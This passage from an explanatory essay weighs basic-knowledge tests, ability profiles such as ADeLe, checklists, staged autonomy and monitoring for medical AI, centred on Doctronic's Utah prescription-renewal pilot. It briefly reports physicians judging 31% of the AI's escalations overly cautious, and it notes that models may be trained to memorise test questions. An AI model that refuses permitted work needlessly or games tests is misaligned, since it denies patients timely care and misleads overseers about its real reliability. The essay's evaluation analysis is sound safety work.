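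*Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests that much of this signal may reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than self-knowledge. On full test sets, classifiers that read a different model's activity usually predicted correctness about as well as those that read the model's own. A hospital could use the signal to choose which cases to check first, but not to confirm a child's weight.

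### When a check is worth having

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and 85% of cases pass a check. The table compares two such checks, using 1,000 cases.

| | Accuracy after a pass | Accuracy after a fail | Errors in 850 passed cases | Errors in 150 failed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative check | 97% | 50% | About 26 | 75 |
| Weak check | 90.5% | 87% | About 81 | About 20 |

A reviewer who looks only at the 150 failed cases will see 75 of the roughly 100 errors with the informative check, but only about 20 with the weak check. That is hardly more than the 15 expected from picking 150 cases at random.

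Whether the check is worth having also depends on costs. If a review always catches an error, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an error is greater than the cost of the review divided by the cost of an error. With the informative check, it makes sense to review only the cases that fail if a review costs between 3% and 50% as much as an error. Below that range the organisation should review everything, and above it nothing, whatever the result of the check. With the weak check, the range shrinks to between 9.5% and 13%.

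When an error could kill someone, a review will often cost far less than 3% of the harm, so a person should look at every case if enough reviewers are available. The check is most useful when reviewers are scarce, or for deciding where they should look most closely.

By the same reasoning, the less a model's expert answers depend on its basic knowledge, the less a test of that knowledge can predict them. On school mathematics, several models in Cui and colleagues' study were about as accurate on the prerequisites of questions they had answered correctly as on questions in general. A test built from such prerequisites would resemble the weak check. It would hold back some models that do the harder work well by another route and admit others that fail at it for unrelated reasons.

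This is a good argument against a broad test of school subjects. It is much weaker when the basic fact is part of the answer, since a report that puts fluid on the wrong side is wrong however the model produced it. Tasks also differ in how much they depend on basic knowledge. When Hu and colleagues supplied correct prerequisites for what they call cognitive tasks, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72%.

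Even that increase may overstate how much the models relied on the facts. On the same tasks, 10 of the 12 models also did better with *incorrect* supplied answers than with none, so part of the benefit may come from seeing how the problem breaks down into steps. Before using a basic question to decide whether to delegate, testers should measure accuracy on the actual work after a pass and after a fail.

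### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

The evidence for predicting success from a broad profile of abilities is better than the evidence for predicting it from basic questions alone. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, such as quantitative reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model assigns the ratings by following written descriptions of each level.

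A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. If its ability in quantitative reasoning is 2 and a question requires level 4, the profile predicts failure. One scale, volume, measures the size of a task. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one addition, although they require no more mathematical ability.

Zhou and colleagues gave 15 models 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then trained a simple program to predict each model's successes from the ratings. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using a model's average score, because it gives every question the same prediction.

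| Questions to predict | Ratings on the ADeLe scales | Language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the ADeLe predictions scored 0.75. An organisation's own cases may differ from public tests at least that much, so 0.75 is probably a better guide than 0.84. The decline was also larger for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the battery had too few questions hard enough for the strongest models to fail.

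Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, describes the predictions as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version in March 2025.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by other researchers, uses the scales' ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model starts writing, which could serve as a warning in individual cases. But a profile draws on a model's results at every level of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether results on easy questions alone would predict success on hard ones, which an admission test of basics assumes.

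### Exams, supervision and checklists in medicine

Medicine has long used similar tests for people. Medical students in the United States usually take Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers the basic sciences, before most of their clinical training. Since 2022, the examiners have reported only whether a candidate passed.

An exam written for people can leave out what every candidate can be assumed to do, such as noticing that no scan is attached, so giving it to a model isn't enough to test the model's basics.

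New doctors then treat patients under supervision, and supervisors let them do more alone as they show they can handle it. Hospitals can build a similar record of a model's performance, but an update can change the model overnight, and the old record may no longer apply.

Surgical teams use checklists to check basic facts in each case. Under the World Health Organization's version, the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the site before the first cut. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied its introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

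A larger study found almost no effect. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after 101 hospitals adopted checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Neither study had a control group of hospitals without checklists over the same period, so other changes could have influenced both results. The Ontario hospitals also had lower death rates to begin with, and some of their staff may have ticked the boxes without making the checks. Operating on the wrong side is so rare that preventing every case would barely change the overall death rate. The Ontario result therefore doesn't show that confirming the side is pointless. But it is a warning that a compulsory check may do little if staff treat it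 as paperwork, and organisations that add checks to AI products could easily repeat the mistake.

### The case for gating and the objections

Prunty and colleagues argue for testing an AI system's basic abilities because employers, who are used to testing applicants only on specialist skills, may otherwise give it work that requires a basic ability nobody thought to test.

A gate also lets testers focus on rare but dangerous conditions. If one chest film in 1,000 is flipped, a random sample of 3,000 films will contain about three flipped ones, too few to tell a good product from a bad one. Testers who flip 300 films themselves can measure the failure rate much more precisely with a tenth as many films.

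One could object that a test of basic knowledge only tests the real task under unusual conditions, and that organisations should always test the real task directly. Where experts can mark the finished work reliably, few kinds of evidence are better than a direct test, because it can reveal errors that nobody put on a list of basics.

A right answer can hide a basic error, as it did in ClinEdge. Testers can check for this by marking the full report and asking about the basic fact in the same cases. The results would also give them the accuracy of reports after a pass and after a fail on the basic question, which they need to decide whether requiring a pass before delegation is worthwhile.

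Developers may also train their models to pass the tests. This helps if the model learns to handle units correctly everywhere, but a model that has only memorised the questions is no safer than before. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the questions private and writing new ones for each test. They should also limit retakes, because a product with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests.

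False alarms are a more serious problem for per-case checks. Suppose a check catches every flipped film but also stops 5% of normal ones. If one film in 1,000 is flipped, the check will stop about 51 films in every 1,000, only one of them flipped. The models that Khan and colleagues tested had false alarm rates far above 5%. A simple program that compares recorded facts will often be a better choice than a model. Testers should measure false alarms on ordinary cases before staff start using a check.

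Requirements that a product must meet before use can also delay real benefits. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the health technology company Doctronic, says that 125,000 people die preventably in the United States each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Some of that difficulty is the price of the medicine, which faster renewals won't change, so the figures don't show how many deaths an AI system would prevent. Delay still does harm, but an admission test should add little delay because testers can put several hundred questions to a product in days, whereas collecting evidence from real patients takes months.

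### Output checks, staged autonomy and monitoring

An organisation can check a model's finished work instead of testing its basic knowledge. This catches errors whatever their cause, and if the check is as dependable as the proof checker Lean, a test of basic knowledge adds almost nothing. A pharmacist's recalculation of a dose comes fairly close to that standard. But checking a chest X-ray report takes nearly as much skill and time as writing one. Separately confirming the patient's identity and the side of the body takes little of either by comparison, and it catches some errors that a hurried reviewer would miss.

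*Staged autonomy* means giving a system more independence as evidence of its safety accumulates. In Doctronic's pilot in Utah, for example, an AI handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, which covers 250 patients, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

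Published accounts differ about the next phase. Healthesystems reports that physicians will review every decision for the following 1,000 patients after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. A sample is less likely to include rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and each patient makes one request, reviewing all 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such error, compared with 10% for a 10% sample.

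In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Counting these second reviews, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, and so could only raise the approval rate.

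Physicians judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations to be overly cautious. If that rate holds for the 28% of requests it declined to renew, about 9% of all requests were false alarms (0.28 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09). Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would risk approving more renewals that a physician would have stopped, so the company would need to report the rates of both errors. These results come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

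*Monitoring* continues after a product is in use, so it can reveal problems that nobody anticipated or that an update introduced. But it works only if someone notices the error, and by then the error may already have harmed a patient. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician had to authorise every request, so the lack of reports shows little about what the AI would do alone. Even if the AI made no serious errors with the first 250 patients, the upper bound on its rate of serious errors would be 1.2% (3/250).

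### What current rules require

None of the main rules that apply to these products requires a separate test of basic knowledge. The European Union's AI Act comes closest in principle. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. Developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use and test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They could include basic knowledge among those measures, but they could also comply by testing only the whole task.

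The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In the United States, software that analyses medical images for diagnosis generally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. Software that gives doctors written recommendations can fall outside the device rules if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice, which leaves them to notice any false premise.

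Prescription renewal differs because the AI is meant to eventually act without a doctor's approval. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Under its 12-month agreement with Doctronic, Utah won't enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

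For each renewal, the pilot's system verifies the patient's identity and looks for reasons not to give the drug before approving it, and it passes uncertain cases to a clinician (Medical Economics, *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*, 2026). An outside team also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses. The state's public description of the safeguards doesn't mention testing the AI's basic knowledge before it handles renewals, such as whether it can reliably tell a daily dose from a single one.

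The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after it was made, and called for the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the programme had grown to include pilots with four companies, and that two large health systems had joined.

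The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether Doctronic's AI should be required to have access to the patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information prescribers normally have when they renew a prescription. An AI that relies on patients' accounts can check for interactions only with the drugs they remember to mention. With the record, it could compare the patient's list of drugs with the recorded one and stop if they disagree.
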